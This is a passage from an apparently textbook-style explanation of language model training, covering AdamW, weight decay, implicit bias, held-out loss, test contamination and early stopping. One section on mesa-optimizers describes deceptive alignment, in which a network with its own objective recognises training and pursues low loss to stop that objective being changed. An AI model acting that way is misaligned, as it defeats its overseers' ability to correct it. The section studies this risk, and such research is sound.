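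*Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) describes each update as a step along the full gradient plus an error that averages to zero. Over many steps the errors partly cancel. A high learning rate makes each error larger, so the weights keep moving around a minimum without settling.

A learning rate that is too high can also make training fail even when there is no noise. Suppose the loss depends on one weight $w$ as $5w^2$, so the slope is $10w$, and $w$ starts at 1. A learning rate of 0.05 moves it halfway to the minimum at 0, and a rate of 0.1 moves it exactly there. With a rate of 0.25, the weight jumps to −1.5, and each later step takes it further from the minimum. A very low rate avoids this but wastes computation. The loss has much sharper curvature along some weights than others, so no single rate suits them all. Developers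 also change the rate during a run, usually lowering it towards the end.

### What AdamW adds

Most developers use a more elaborate update than plain gradient descent. The usual choice is AdamW, which *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) describes as the default in many software frameworks. AdamW keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient $g_t$ and one of the gradient's square:

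$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

Both averages start at 0, which makes them too small at first. AdamW corrects this by dividing them by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$, which gives $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$. The update is then

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \left( \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon} + \lambda \theta_t \right)$$

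*Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017), which introduced AdamW, sets $\beta_1$ to 0.9, $\beta_2$ to 0.999 and $\epsilon$ to $10^{-8}$, which only prevents division by zero. The fraction gives each weight its own step size, which depends much more on how consistent the gradient is than on how large it is. If one weight's gradient is 10 at every step and another's is 0.001, plain gradient descent moves the first 10,000 times as far, while AdamW's fraction moves both by about $\eta$. If a weight's gradient alternates between 1 and −1, the running average of its gradient stays near 0.05 in size, and the weight moves only about 5% as far.

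Adam (AdamW without the last term) and plain SGD can produce very different results. In *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training*, four Adam runs with different random seeds all reached a validation loss of 3.11, while plain SGD ended between 5.05 and 6.13. These losses correspond to a perplexity of 22 for Adam and at least 156 for SGD. A modified version of SGD reached 3.24 to 3.26, so most of the gap can be closed without Adam.

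The last term, $\lambda\theta_t$, is weight decay, which moves every weight towards zero by the same fraction at each step, regardless of the loss. According to *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), 0.1 has become "a kind of default" for $\lambda$ in language-model pretraining. With a learning rate of 0.003, each step then shrinks the weights by 0.03%, and a weight whose gradient stayed at zero would lose about a quarter of its size in 1,000 steps.

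Before AdamW, common software added a penalty on the squared size of the weights to the loss. With plain SGD, this has the same effect as weight decay. But in Adam, the penalty becomes part of the gradient and is divided by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$, so weights with large gradients shrink less than others. Loshchilov and Hutter moved the decay outside the fraction so that all weights would shrink by the same proportion. Their evidence came from image classification, where the change reduced test error by about 15% in relative terms.

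Weight decay is traditionally used to discourage a network from fitting peculiarities of the training set. D'Angelo and colleagues argue that this isn't why it helps large language models, which train on most of their text about once and have little chance to overfit. In their experiments, weight decay lowered the training loss itself. A transformer rescales the values between its layers, so doubling all the weights in some of its parts leaves the output unchanged. A step of the same size then has only half the effect. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) therefore measures the size of each update relative to the size of the weights, called the effective learning rate. Without decay, the weights grow, which lowers the effective learning rate.

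This explains why training runs with weight decay commonly start with a higher loss than runs without it but end with a lower one, a pattern reported in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026). *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tested the explanation in a network of 124 million weights. Turning weight decay off and adjusting the ordinary learning rate to give the same effective learning rate largely reproduced the loss curve of the run with decay. *MuonGS* (2026) notes that effective learning rate also helps explain why SGD does worse than Adam.

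The benefit of weight decay can be small. In the runs with 130 million weights, the best setting reduced the validation loss from 3.112 to 3.096. Weight decay matters much more when developers repeat the same text many times. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that removing it severely worsened the validation loss over 96 epochs.

### Different weights with the same loss

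Many settings of the weights can give the same training loss. Some differ in ways that never affect the predictions. For example, swapping two units inside a layer, along with all their connections, only reorders the weights. Other settings make the same predictions on the training text but different ones on other text.

Suppose a model multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results. Its only training example has inputs of 1 and 1 and a target of 2, so any two weights that add up to 2 fit perfectly. The loss has the same slope with respect to both weights, so gradient descent changes them by equal amounts. Starting from (0, 0), it ends at (1, 1). Starting from (2, −2), it ends at (3, −1). Given the new inputs 1 and 0, the first model predicts 1 and the second predicts 3. Both models have the same training loss, so which one training produces depends on the starting point and the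 update rule. Researchers call this kind of preference implicit bias because it comes from the training procedure, without an explicit term in the loss.

*Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) identifies which solution gradient descent reaches in a simplified language model. The values that represent each context stay fixed, and training changes only the output weights. If each context has more values than there are distinct contexts, and no context's values are a linear combination of the others', moving the weights in any of infinitely many directions brings the loss towards its minimum.

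For tokens that follow a context in the training text, gradient descent makes the differences between their scores match the logarithms of the ratios of their frequencies. For "tea" and "coffee", the difference settles at ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Tokens that never follow the context should have a probability of 0, which softmax can't produce, so their scores keep falling relative to the others and the weights grow without limit. Thrampoulidis proves that the growing part of the weights approaches the direction that, for weights of a given size, maximizes the smallest gap between the scores of tokens that occurred and tokens that didn't, even though the loss has no term for this.

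The theorem is of little use for predicting which solution a real language model reaches, because real training changes every layer, covers far more contexts than there are values per context, and normally uses AdamW, whose weight decay works against unlimited growth of the weights. Still, it shows that even in a very simple case, a low training loss doesn't fully determine the network, and gradient descent can systematically favor some solutions over others.

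Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, offer less direct evidence from larger networks. They trained models with up to 20 billion weights on 500 billion tokens, some with the standard loss and others with altered versions of it. The models reached similar perplexities, but some concentrated their probability on fewer tokens than others, and they later differed in how well they learned to reason. Because their training objectives also differed, these results can't be attributed to implicit bias alone.

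### Being selected by a loss and pursuing it

Training changes the weights in ways that lower the loss, but it doesn't follow that the trained network represents the loss or tries to reduce it. Separate software calculates the loss and changes the weights, and the network never receives the loss as an input. To give "2" a high probability after "The square root of 4 is", the network must have memorized the answer or be able to work it out, but it doesn't need to represent the cross-entropy loss.

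In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner makes the corresponding argument about reinforcement learning, in which a system takes actions and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. Turner calls a system a "reward optimizer" if, when it can either get the reward without completing the task or complete the task without getting the reward, it reliably chooses the reward. Suppose a robot earns a reward each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each update strengthens the calculations that led to the reward, such as those for recognising rubbish and moving towards the bin. The robot can succeed without any calculation about reward, so training may have no such calculation to strengthen.

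One objection is that training favours whatever earns the most reward, so it should eventually produce systems that seek reward. Turner replies that training also favours everything that always accompanies the reward. If a robot earns a reward exactly when rubbish reaches the bin, we can't tell from its record whether it aims for reward or for clean floors. He adds that evolution selected people for leaving offspring without making offspring their main aim.

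He extends the point to loss signals. Wu and colleagues show that the gradient for one next-token prediction is the same as in a one-step reinforcement learning task. In that task, the model picks a token according to its probabilities and receives a reward of 1 divided by the token's probability if it matches the text, or 0 if it doesn't. In the three-token example, the correct token has a probability of 0.245, so the reward for a match is about 4.1.

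Turner's argument doesn't rule out a system that pursues reward. He later conceded that language models may already have ideas about reward when reinforcement learning begins, because their pretraining text discusses it, and that reinforcement learning might strengthen those ideas. Pretraining text also discusses loss functions, but a model can predict that text without trying to lower its own loss.

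Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, accept the same distinction. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because its designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap doesn't search for anything. They worry that training might produce a network that does search. They define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system, and they call a trained network of this kind a "mesa-optimizer".

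The network's internal objective could differ from the training objective. For example, a system could be trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Its training score would be the same whether it learned to aim for doors or for red things. If it learned to aim for red things, then in a maze with blue doors and red objects, it might skilfully navigate to a red object instead of a door.

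Hubinger and colleagues argue that varied tasks favour internal search. In their simple model, training has a limited capacity for finding good behaviour and must divide it among $N$ different situations. A network that can search applies its full searching ability to each situation as it arises. Adding one unit of searching ability is worthwhile if training can produce it using fewer than $N$ units of its capacity, so the advantage of search grows with the variety of situations. They also suggest that predicting people may require something like human judgement, including motives. This matters for next-token prediction because people wrote most of the text.

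The same paper also gives reasons why training might not produce a search procedure. A network with little computation available for each output may do better with ready-made rules, and gradient descent can only find a search procedure if the partial versions on the way to it also lower the loss. Teacher forcing is another reason, since no prediction changes the text that follows and a base model therefore gains nothing during training from steering that text towards an outcome. It might still gain from an internal search when predicting the next move in a chess game.

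*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) states that next-word prediction can produce a mesa-optimizer, whose objective only has to agree with the loss on the training data. Even a mesa-optimizer would not necessarily pursue low loss. The main exception is what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, where a network with some other objective understands that it is in training and pursues low loss to prevent changes to that objective.

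Good predictions on ordinary text can't show which of these possibilities is true, because all of them lead to good predictions. A more useful experiment would let a trained model choose what text it receives next. One option could be a single word repeated for pages, which is very easy to predict, and the other a text that the model needs for its task. If the model consistently chose the repeated word, across many settings and without instructions to seek predictable text, that would be evidence that it pursues low loss.

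Behaviour alone would not settle whether a network is an optimizer, because Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure. Researchers would also need to find candidate outputs and their scores inside the network, change the scores, and check that the choice changes accordingly. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues considered this hard, because researchers had limited ways to interpret networks and no precise general definition of an optimizer. Researchers would also need to know what the scores measure. A network that compares chess moves by how likely they are to win is running a search, but it is searching for a good move, not for a low loss.

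## Measuring the loss on text kept out of training

Measuring the loss on held-out text gives a single number, such as an average of 2.50 nats per token. Developers use this number to estimate the loss on text that nobody has collected yet.

### Expected loss and the generalisation gap

Imagine drawing new documents without end from the source that supplied the training set. The model's average loss over all of them is its expected loss. Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data*, write it as

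$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mu}\left[\ell(Z, w)\right]$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights, $Z$ for a random document from the source $\mu$, and $\ell$ for the average loss per token on that document. The training loss $\hat{\mathcal{L}}$ is the average of $\ell$ over the documents in the training set, and the generalisation gap is $\mathcal{L} - \hat{\mathcal{L}}$. If the training loss is 2.40 and the held-out loss is 2.50, the estimated gap is 0.10.

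Held-out loss is usually higher than training loss, because training lowers the training loss directly. A larger gap between the two doesn't always mean a worse model. Kavian and colleagues trained models with different context lengths on TinyStories, a collection of short stories in simple English. Over a wide range, longer contexts lowered the loss on both the training stories and new ones, but they typically lowered the training loss more, which widened the gap. Held-out loss is therefore a better measure than the gap for comparing how well models predict new text.

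The same paper proves an upper limit on the average gap. The limit rises with the amount of information the weights contain about the training text, and it falls with the square root of the number of training tokens. In the simplest version, a context of 1,000 tokens multiplies the limit by more than 4,000. The theorem therefore shows which quantities matter but is of little use for predicting a real model's gap.

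### How precise the average is

Suppose a developer measures the loss on 1,000 documents of similar length. The average is 2.50, and the standard deviation between the documents' own averages is 0.6. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured average and the expected loss, is

$$\frac{0.6}{\sqrt{1000}} = 0.019$$

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error with every test result. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured loss, here from 2.46 to 2.54. Halving the standard error takes four times as many documents, and reducing it to 0.005 takes 14,400 documents.

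Repeating the measurement with the same model and documents is not useful, because the loss is computed directly from the model's probabilities and will be practically identical. When a test has the model write out an answer, the random choice of tokens adds noise. Miller advises scoring the probabilities instead wherever the test allows it.

Token losses within a document are correlated, so treating each token as a separate observation understates the standard error. If each document has 1,000 tokens, the held-out set contains a million of them. With a standard deviation of 3 nats between tokens, treating them as independent would give a standard error of $3/\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}$, or 0.003, which is about six times too small. Averages over 1,000 independent tokens would have a standard deviation of only 0.09, but the document averages in this example have a standard deviation of 0.6. Losses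 are correlated partly because some kinds of text are harder to predict than others, as poetry is harder than standard legal wording, which is easy almost throughout. Each token is also part of the context for later ones, so a single strange word can raise the loss at several positions.

Miller gives a correction for observations that come in groups, or clusters. When the number of observations $n$ is large, it comes to

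$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}$$

$D_c$ is the sum of the differences between each score in cluster $c$ and the overall average. When scores in a cluster are alike, these differences mostly have the same sign, so they add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. For documents of equal length, the corrected standard error is essentially that of the document averages, 0.019. Miller applied the correction to DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Understated standard errors seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

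Sometimes even a document is too small a unit. If 50 of the 1,000 documents are pages that one shop's website generated from the same template, they supply little more information than a single page. The developer can then treat each website as a cluster.

### Comparing two models

Suppose a second model has a loss of 2.49 on the same documents, also with a standard error of 0.019. Treated as two separate measurements, the difference of 0.01 has a standard error of 0.027 and could easily be chance. But the two models probably find the same documents hard. Subtracting one model's loss from the other's on each document removes the variation they share. The standard error of the average difference is

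$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B\,r}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two models' losses across documents. If $r$ is 0.99, the standard error falls to 0.0027, and a difference of 0.01 is nearly four times as large. If $r$ is only 0.5, the standard error is still 0.019. The comparison costs nothing extra, since the developer has already calculated every loss it needs. For models with different tokenizers, the same subtraction works with bits per byte.

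A clear difference in loss between two models may come from their random seeds rather than their training methods. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimate that the loss varies by roughly 0.02 between runs that differ only in their seed. To compare methods that differ by 0.01, a developer therefore needs several runs of each, however large the held-out set.

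### Choosing the text to hold back

The simplest held-out set is a random sample of whole documents. If individual documents were split, a model could train on half of an article and then be tested on the other half.

Kaplan and colleagues reserved 660 million tokens, or 2.9%, of a collection of 20.3 million web pages containing 22.9 billion tokens. If the reserved pages were of average length, there were about 585,000 of them. With the standard deviation of 0.6 from the earlier example, the standard error would be about 0.0008. Most comparisons need less precision, but a set this large also has enough text to measure the loss on less common subjects separately. Precision depends on the number of documents reserved, so 14,400 documents give the same standard error whether they are 10% of the collection or far less. Kaplan and colleagues call their reserved text a test set, but in some experiments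 they also used its loss to decide when to stop training, which makes it a validation set.

A random split works only for people who control the training data. Outsiders who want to test a finished model can use text published after its training data were collected. Tan and colleagues, whose compression scores appeared earlier, regularly collect new text for this purpose. For their July 2026 test they removed near-copies and took 500 samples in each of 14 categories. They cut each sample to at most 3,584 tokens under each of eight tokenizers, so that every model was tested on the same text.

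If the split is by date, the held-out text is newer than the training text and mentions new people, products and events, so a higher loss may be due to changes in the world as well as to the model's limits. The loss on later text is arguably more relevant for a model that people will use next year. It is less suitable for measuring the generalisation gap, which is defined for training and held-out text from the same source.

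Developers can also hold back entire kinds of text. Kaplan and colleagues trained models on web pages linked from Reddit, then tested them on reserved pages from the same source and on Wikipedia, general web text and two collections of books.

### Copies of the held-out text in the training set

Suppose 5% of the held-out tokens are in passages that the model has memorised, and its loss on them is 0.1 when it would normally be 2.5. The average becomes

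$$0.95 \times 2.5 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 2.38$$

In the earlier example, the drop of 0.12 is more than six standard errors. Adding more documents from the same collection would only make the misleading average more precise.

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, looked for such copies in four standard collections of English text. One of their programs finds passages of at least 50 tokens that occur more than once. It sorts every position in the collection by the text that follows it, which puts repeated passages next to each other. Another program finds nearly identical documents. It breaks each document into overlapping runs of five tokens, estimates the share of runs two documents have in common, then checks likely pairs by counting the edits needed to turn one into the other.

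The second program found a near-copy in the training set for 4.6% of the validation documents in C4, a large collection of web pages, and for 14.4% in RealNews, a collection of news articles. Both collections had already been filtered for duplicates. The RealNews filter excluded articles whose first 100 characters matched, but it could miss an agency story that appeared on two sites with different opening words. Many near-copies in C4 were pages generated from templates, such as flight advertisements that differ only in the cities and dates. One 61-word sentence about wedding design occurred 61,036 times in C4's training set and 61 times in its validation set.

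Lee and colleagues then measured existing models' perplexity separately on the copied and unique documents. The last column below gives the difference in loss, in nats, between the full set and the unique documents.

| Model | Perplexity, all documents | Copied | Unique | Reduction in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL | 21.77 | 10.11 | 23.58 | 0.080 |
| GROVER-Base | 15.44 | 13.77 | 15.73 | 0.019 |
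| GROVER-XL | 9.15 | 7.68 | 9.45 | 0.032 |

Memorisation may not explain all of the advantage on copied text, because template pages are easy to predict anyway. But Lee and colleagues also trained models on C4 with and without its duplicates. On validation documents with copies in the original training set, the models trained without duplicates had significantly higher perplexity than those trained with them. On unique documents, the smaller models had similar perplexities with or without duplicates in training. At least part of the advantage therefore came from having seen the copies.

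These copies don't make the measurement wrong if its purpose is to estimate the expected loss on new text from the same source. If 4.6% of all pages from that source are near-copies of others, a new random sample will contain about as many, and a low loss on them is part of the expected loss. But the same average is a poor estimate of how well the model predicts unfamiliar text. Reporting the loss on unique documents as well, as Lee and colleagues did, gives both estimates.

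The usual precaution is to remove duplicates before dividing the text into sets, as *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) recommends, so that copies can't end up in both the training and held-out sets. When Lee and colleagues found the same text in several sets, they kept the held-out copy and removed the one in the training set. Developers who skip this step can still report any remaining overlap. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a validation set taken from a different part of a web collection. It shared no web addresses with the training set but contained 45 exact copies of training documents, about 0.8% of its documents. Most were standard filler pages. That count excludes near-copies, which the C4 results suggest can be much more common.

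A search for matching words cannot find every kind of overlap. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) argues that what counts as a duplicate depends on the model, because two differently worded documents with the same meaning can produce the same gradients in a capable network. But if a model predicts a news report better after training on another report of the same event, that may be the kind of generalisation developers want.

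### Contaminated tests

Published tests are especially likely to leak, because people copy them onto websites that later become training data. *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed* (2025) found that the Pile, a public collection of training text, contains two thirds of the sentences in the evaluation sets of LibriSpeech, a standard speech-recognition test. Those sentences contain about 300,000 tokens, or about a millionth of the Pile's 300 billion.

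In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 to 344 million weights on web text to which they had added between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. For the largest model, one copy was about 0.02% of the training tokens. The researchers estimated the lowest loss that a model could reach on these solutions without training on the test set. They fitted a curve to the loss at different amounts of computation and extended it until it levelled off, at 3.59 nats. Almost all the models trained on one or more copies had a loss below that level.

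The leak affected the loss at far fewer copies than it took to affect the models' answers. The models solved almost no problems with ten copies or fewer and most of them with about 100, but their scores fell back to almost zero when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers. Rewording is therefore a useful check for people who can't search the training set, though a reworded text may also be harder or easier to predict than the original.

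The result for a single copy is less certain than it looks. The minimum of 3.59 was extrapolated from five small models, with one training run for each combination of size and number of copies. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the result may conflict with earlier work, which found that models don't memorise text word for word after seeing it once. They also found that further training on fresh text weakens the effect, so one copy among trillions of tokens might matter much less than one among billions.

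Testing on text newer than the model greatly reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. A program published in July 2026 can contain functions copied from an old project, and a new article can quote an old one. Tan and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that a recent publication date is not enough to show that a test set is clean. Recent text can also enter the training data of later models, so a test based on it has to be replaced regularly.

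### Using the same held-out text many times

Suppose a developer trains 20 models that all have the same expected loss, measures each with a standard error of 0.019 nats, and keeps the one with the lowest result. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the 20 results is on average 1.87 standard errors below the true loss, so the chosen model looks about 0.035 nats better than it is. With 1,000 models the gap would be about 0.06 nats, so it grows slowly with the number of models.

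Those figures are too pessimistic when all the models read the same documents, because an unusually hard set of documents raises every model's loss without changing which model ranks first. With a correlation of 0.99 between the models' errors, the best of 20 models looks only about 0.0035 better than it is. The models still share an error, which is the ordinary sampling error of a single measurement.

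A more serious problem arises when each result influences what the developer tries next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrate this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). Each record has 10,000 random numbers and a random label of 1 or −1, so no method can predict the labels of new records with more than 50% accuracy. An analyst has 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out ones. By chance, some of the columns of numbers are slightly correlated with the labels. The analyst keeps only columns whose correlation has the same sign in both sets and is large enough in both, then combines the 500 that are strongest in the training set. The resulting predictor is right more than 63% of the time on both the training and held-out records, but it does no better than guessing on fresh ones. The held-out accuracy was misleading because the analyst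 had already used those records to choose the columns.

Dwork and colleagues propose a program called Thresholdout, which controls the analyst's access to the held-out set. For each quantity the analyst wants to check, it compares the averages on the training set and the held-out set. If the two are close, it returns only the training average. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out average with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. The analyst learns very little about the held-out records, so it is hard to fit anything to them. The number of questions the program can safely answer grows exponentially with the number of held-out records, provided the analyst doesn't overfit too often. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy close to 50%.

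The method would be awkward for comparing language models. The proof covers quantities between 0 and 1, but the loss of a token has no upper limit. A developer could cap the loss at 10 nats and divide it by 10, but the experiment's threshold of 0.04 would then correspond to 0.4 nats, which is far larger than the differences between checkpoints. A smaller threshold would require many more held-out documents. The experiment also used less cautious settings than the proof requires.

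Evidence from practice suggests that reuse often does much less harm than this example might lead one to expect. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled images that researchers had used to compare models for almost ten years. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. If $S$ is the old test set, from a source $D$, and $S'$ is the new one, from a source $D'$, the difference in a model's error rate has three parts:

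$$L_S - L_{S'} = \underbrace{(L_S - L_D)}_{\text{reuse}} + \underbrace{(L_D - L_{D'})}_{\text{change of source}} + \underbrace{(L_{D'} - L_{S'})}_{\text{sampling error}}$$

Recht and colleagues call the sampling error the "generalization gap", which is a different use of the term from the one above.

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, and sampling error could explain only about one point. Later models increased their advantage over earlier ones. The best model on the old ImageNet test led AlexNet, a much older model, by 26.4 points on that test and by 28.2 points on the new images. If reuse of the old tests were the main cause of the drop, this advantage should have shrunk, because the designers of later models had more old results to learn from. The order of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues conclude that their new images were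 slightly harder, and they could almost restore the old scores by selecting only the easiest candidate images.

In the example by Dwork and colleagues, the analyst used the held-out set to check thousands of separate columns, and the data contained no real pattern. Image researchers mostly tested complete models, and many of their changes were real improvements. A developer who compares a few dozen training runs by their average loss is more like the image researchers. But repeated small revisions can still overfit to the held-out set when the real gains are small, as happened to the Kaggle competitor who fell from second place to below a baseline.

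### Text unlike the sample

The ImageNet result also shows that a small change of source can matter a lot. The new images came from the same website and a similar period, but the remaining differences still lowered the models' accuracy by more than ten points. The source of held-out text likewise includes every rule for collecting and cleaning it. If developers filter out badly formatted pages before splitting their data, the held-out loss is an estimate for well-formatted pages only.

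Kaplan and colleagues found that as models grew, the loss on books and Wikipedia fell along with the loss on the reserved web pages, with a nearly constant difference between them. Among these models, which were all trained on the same text, the loss on the reserved pages was therefore a good guide to which model would do best on the other kinds of text, though not to what its loss would be.

The pattern is less reliable for models with different training data. Tan and colleagues tested marin-8b-base and Llama 3.1 8B, which have 8 billion weights each. The two models were almost equal on news, which they compressed to 8.02% and 8.01% of its original size, and on English fiction, at 9.91% and 9.89%. But Llama compressed encyclopedia articles in other languages to 7.45%, and marin only to 10.45%. A developer who tested them only on English news and fiction would not see this difference, however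 many documents the test contained.

Testing on more documents from the same source reduces the sampling error but can't show whether the loss differs on other kinds of text. Developers have to measure the loss separately on the kinds of text they expect in use. Even then, the model predicts each token from context taken from the sample, whereas in generation it also has to continue from its own output.

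## Stopping when the held-out loss starts to rise

After a large network stops getting better at predicting text it wasn't trained on, it can still lower its training loss by fitting peculiarities of the training set, such as the exact wording of a particular article. The held-out loss then rises while the training loss keeps falling, which researchers call overfitting. The simplest remedy is early stopping, in which developers measure the held-out loss at intervals and keep the weights from the point where it was lowest.

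Overfitting is mainly a problem when a model makes several full passes, or epochs, through the training set. Training runs that use almost all of their text only once rarely overfit, and they usually stop at a planned budget rather than when the held-out loss rises.

### The procedure

Early stopping has one main setting, called patience, which is the number of evaluations in a row without a new lowest loss that developers will accept before they stop. The program works as follows:

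1. Train on the training set for a fixed interval, such as one epoch.
2. Measure the average loss on the validation set without changing the weights.
3. If the loss is the lowest so far, save a checkpoint and set a counter to 0. Otherwise, add 1 to the counter.
4. If the counter has reached the patience, stop and restore the saved checkpoint. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

The table follows a run with a patience of 2.

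| Epoch | Validation loss | Counter | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.10 | 0 | Save |
| 2 | 3.82 | 0 | Save |
| 3 | 3.70 | 0 | Save |
| 4 | 3.66 | 0 | Save |
| 5 | 3.65 | 0 | Save |
| 6 | 3.67 | 1 | Continue |
| 7 | 3.71 | 2 | Stop and restore epoch 5 |

Training stops after epoch 7, but the finished model has the weights from epoch 5. Each new best checkpoint can overwrite the last, so the program stores only one extra copy of the weights. A patience of 1 would have stopped the run after epoch 6 and restored the same checkpoint. The loss might have dropped to 3.60 in epoch 8, but the program would have had to run that epoch to measure it.

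Because the validation loss decides which checkpoint to keep, a fair final score still needs a separate test set.

Prechelt's *Early Stopping* compares the basic textbook rule, which stops at the first rise in validation error and restores the previous weights, with more tolerant rules. One stops when the error is more than a chosen percentage above its lowest value so far. For example, the loss at epoch 7 in the table is 1.6% above its minimum, so a 1% threshold would be exceeded there and a 2% threshold would not. Another rule divides the percentage rise by a measure of how fast the training error is improving, because a network that is still learning quickly is more likely to recover from a rise.

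His third rule is similar to patience, but it stops the run after a set number of successive rises in the validation loss, rather than a set number of evaluations without a new minimum. If the loss goes 3.65, 3.70, 3.68, 3.66, a patience of 3 ends the run, while a rule that waits for three successive rises lets it continue because the loss rose only once.

### Stopping on noise

Real validation curves are bumpy. Prechelt shows one from a small network trained on data about glass, with 16 local minima before severe overfitting began at around epoch 400. The lowest was at epoch 205. Training to epoch 400 took about seven times as long as stopping shortly after the first deep minimum, at epoch 45, and reduced the validation error by only 1.1%.

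Prechelt recorded where 14 stopping rules would have ended each of 1,296 training runs on 12 problems. Slower rules, which wait longer before stopping, reduced the error on new examples by about 4% on average, but training took about four times as long. The fastest rules found the best validation result of the run in about 60% of cases, and the slowest in about 80%. These percentages are a poor guide to language models because his networks had at most 32 hidden units and his datasets at most 7,200 examples.

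Noise can easily end a run too soon. If the true validation loss falls by 0.005 nats between evaluations, but the movement of the weights from batch to batch adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01 nats to each measurement, then the difference between two successive measurements has a standard deviation of 0.014 nats. The loss therefore appears to rise 36% of the time. With a patience of 1, the program will more likely than not stop within two comparisons, even though the model is still improving.

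Using more validation text doesn't remove this kind of error, because the weights have moved. Evaluating less often helps, because the real improvement between evaluations is larger. Lowering the learning rate also helps, because the weights move less.

Stopping a run too early loses any improvement that would have followed, while stopping too late wastes computation but still leaves the program with the best checkpoint. It therefore makes sense to choose a long patience when computation is plentiful and text is scarce.

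### Why stopping limits overfitting

Regularisation is any change to training that discourages a network from fitting its training set too closely. Early stopping does this without changing the loss, because the network learns some things much sooner than others. A pattern that occurs in thousands of documents produces similar gradients in many batches, and the updates add up. A peculiarity of one document affects the gradient only when that document is in the batch.

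A model with two weights shows the effect. The loss on new text is lowest when the first weight is 1 and the second is 0. The first weight matters for many predictions, so the training set gives the right value for it. The second matters for few, and by chance its best value on the training set is 10. Leaving out the part of the loss that no weights can remove, the two losses are

$$L_{\text{train}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 - 1)^2 + \tfrac{0.01}{2}(w_2 - 10)^2$$

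$$L_{\text{held-out}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 - 1)^2 + \tfrac{0.01}{2}\,w_2^2$$

Both weights start at 0. If $h$ is the curvature of the loss along a weight (1 for the first and 0.01 for the second) and $w^*$ is the weight's best value on the training set, then after $t$ steps of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ the weight is

$$w_t = w^*\left(1 - (1 - \eta h)^t\right)$$

With a learning rate of 0.1, training goes as follows.

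| Steps | First weight | Second weight | Training loss | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 30 | 0.958 | 0.296 | 0.472 | 0.001 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 2.593 | 0.274 | 0.034 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 9.503 | 0.001 | 0.452 |

By step 30 the model has learned the real pattern and hardly any of the accidental one. After that, almost all of the fall in training loss comes from fitting the accidental pattern, and the held-out loss rises nearly to its starting value.

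Adding a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$ for each weight to the training loss has a similar effect to early stopping. Each weight then settles at a fraction $h/(h+\lambda)$ of its best training value, so the penalty also shrinks weights the most in weakly curved directions. With $\lambda = 1/(\eta t)$, which is 0.33 at step 30, the second weight settles at 0.29, almost the same as with early stopping. The first settles at only 0.75, so the two methods aren't equivalent. The calculation assumes plain gradient descent, whereas AdamW gives each weight its own step size.

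Early stopping helps much less when there is plenty of data. Amari, Murata and colleagues developed a statistical theory of overtraining for networks that can represent the true probabilities exactly. They found that when the number of examples is very large, early stopping reduces the expected loss only slightly, even if training stops at the ideal moment. With that much data, the weights that best fit the training set are already close to the weights that best predict new examples.

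### An early rule for language models

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues used early stopping to measure how the loss of a language model depends on the amount of training text. They trained a network with 36 layers on subsets of their web pages and stopped each run when the loss on their "test" set, in effect a validation set, no longer fell. They found that the lowest loss followed a simple formula for a dataset of $D$ tokens:

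$$L(D) \approx \left(\frac{5.4 \times 10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095}$$

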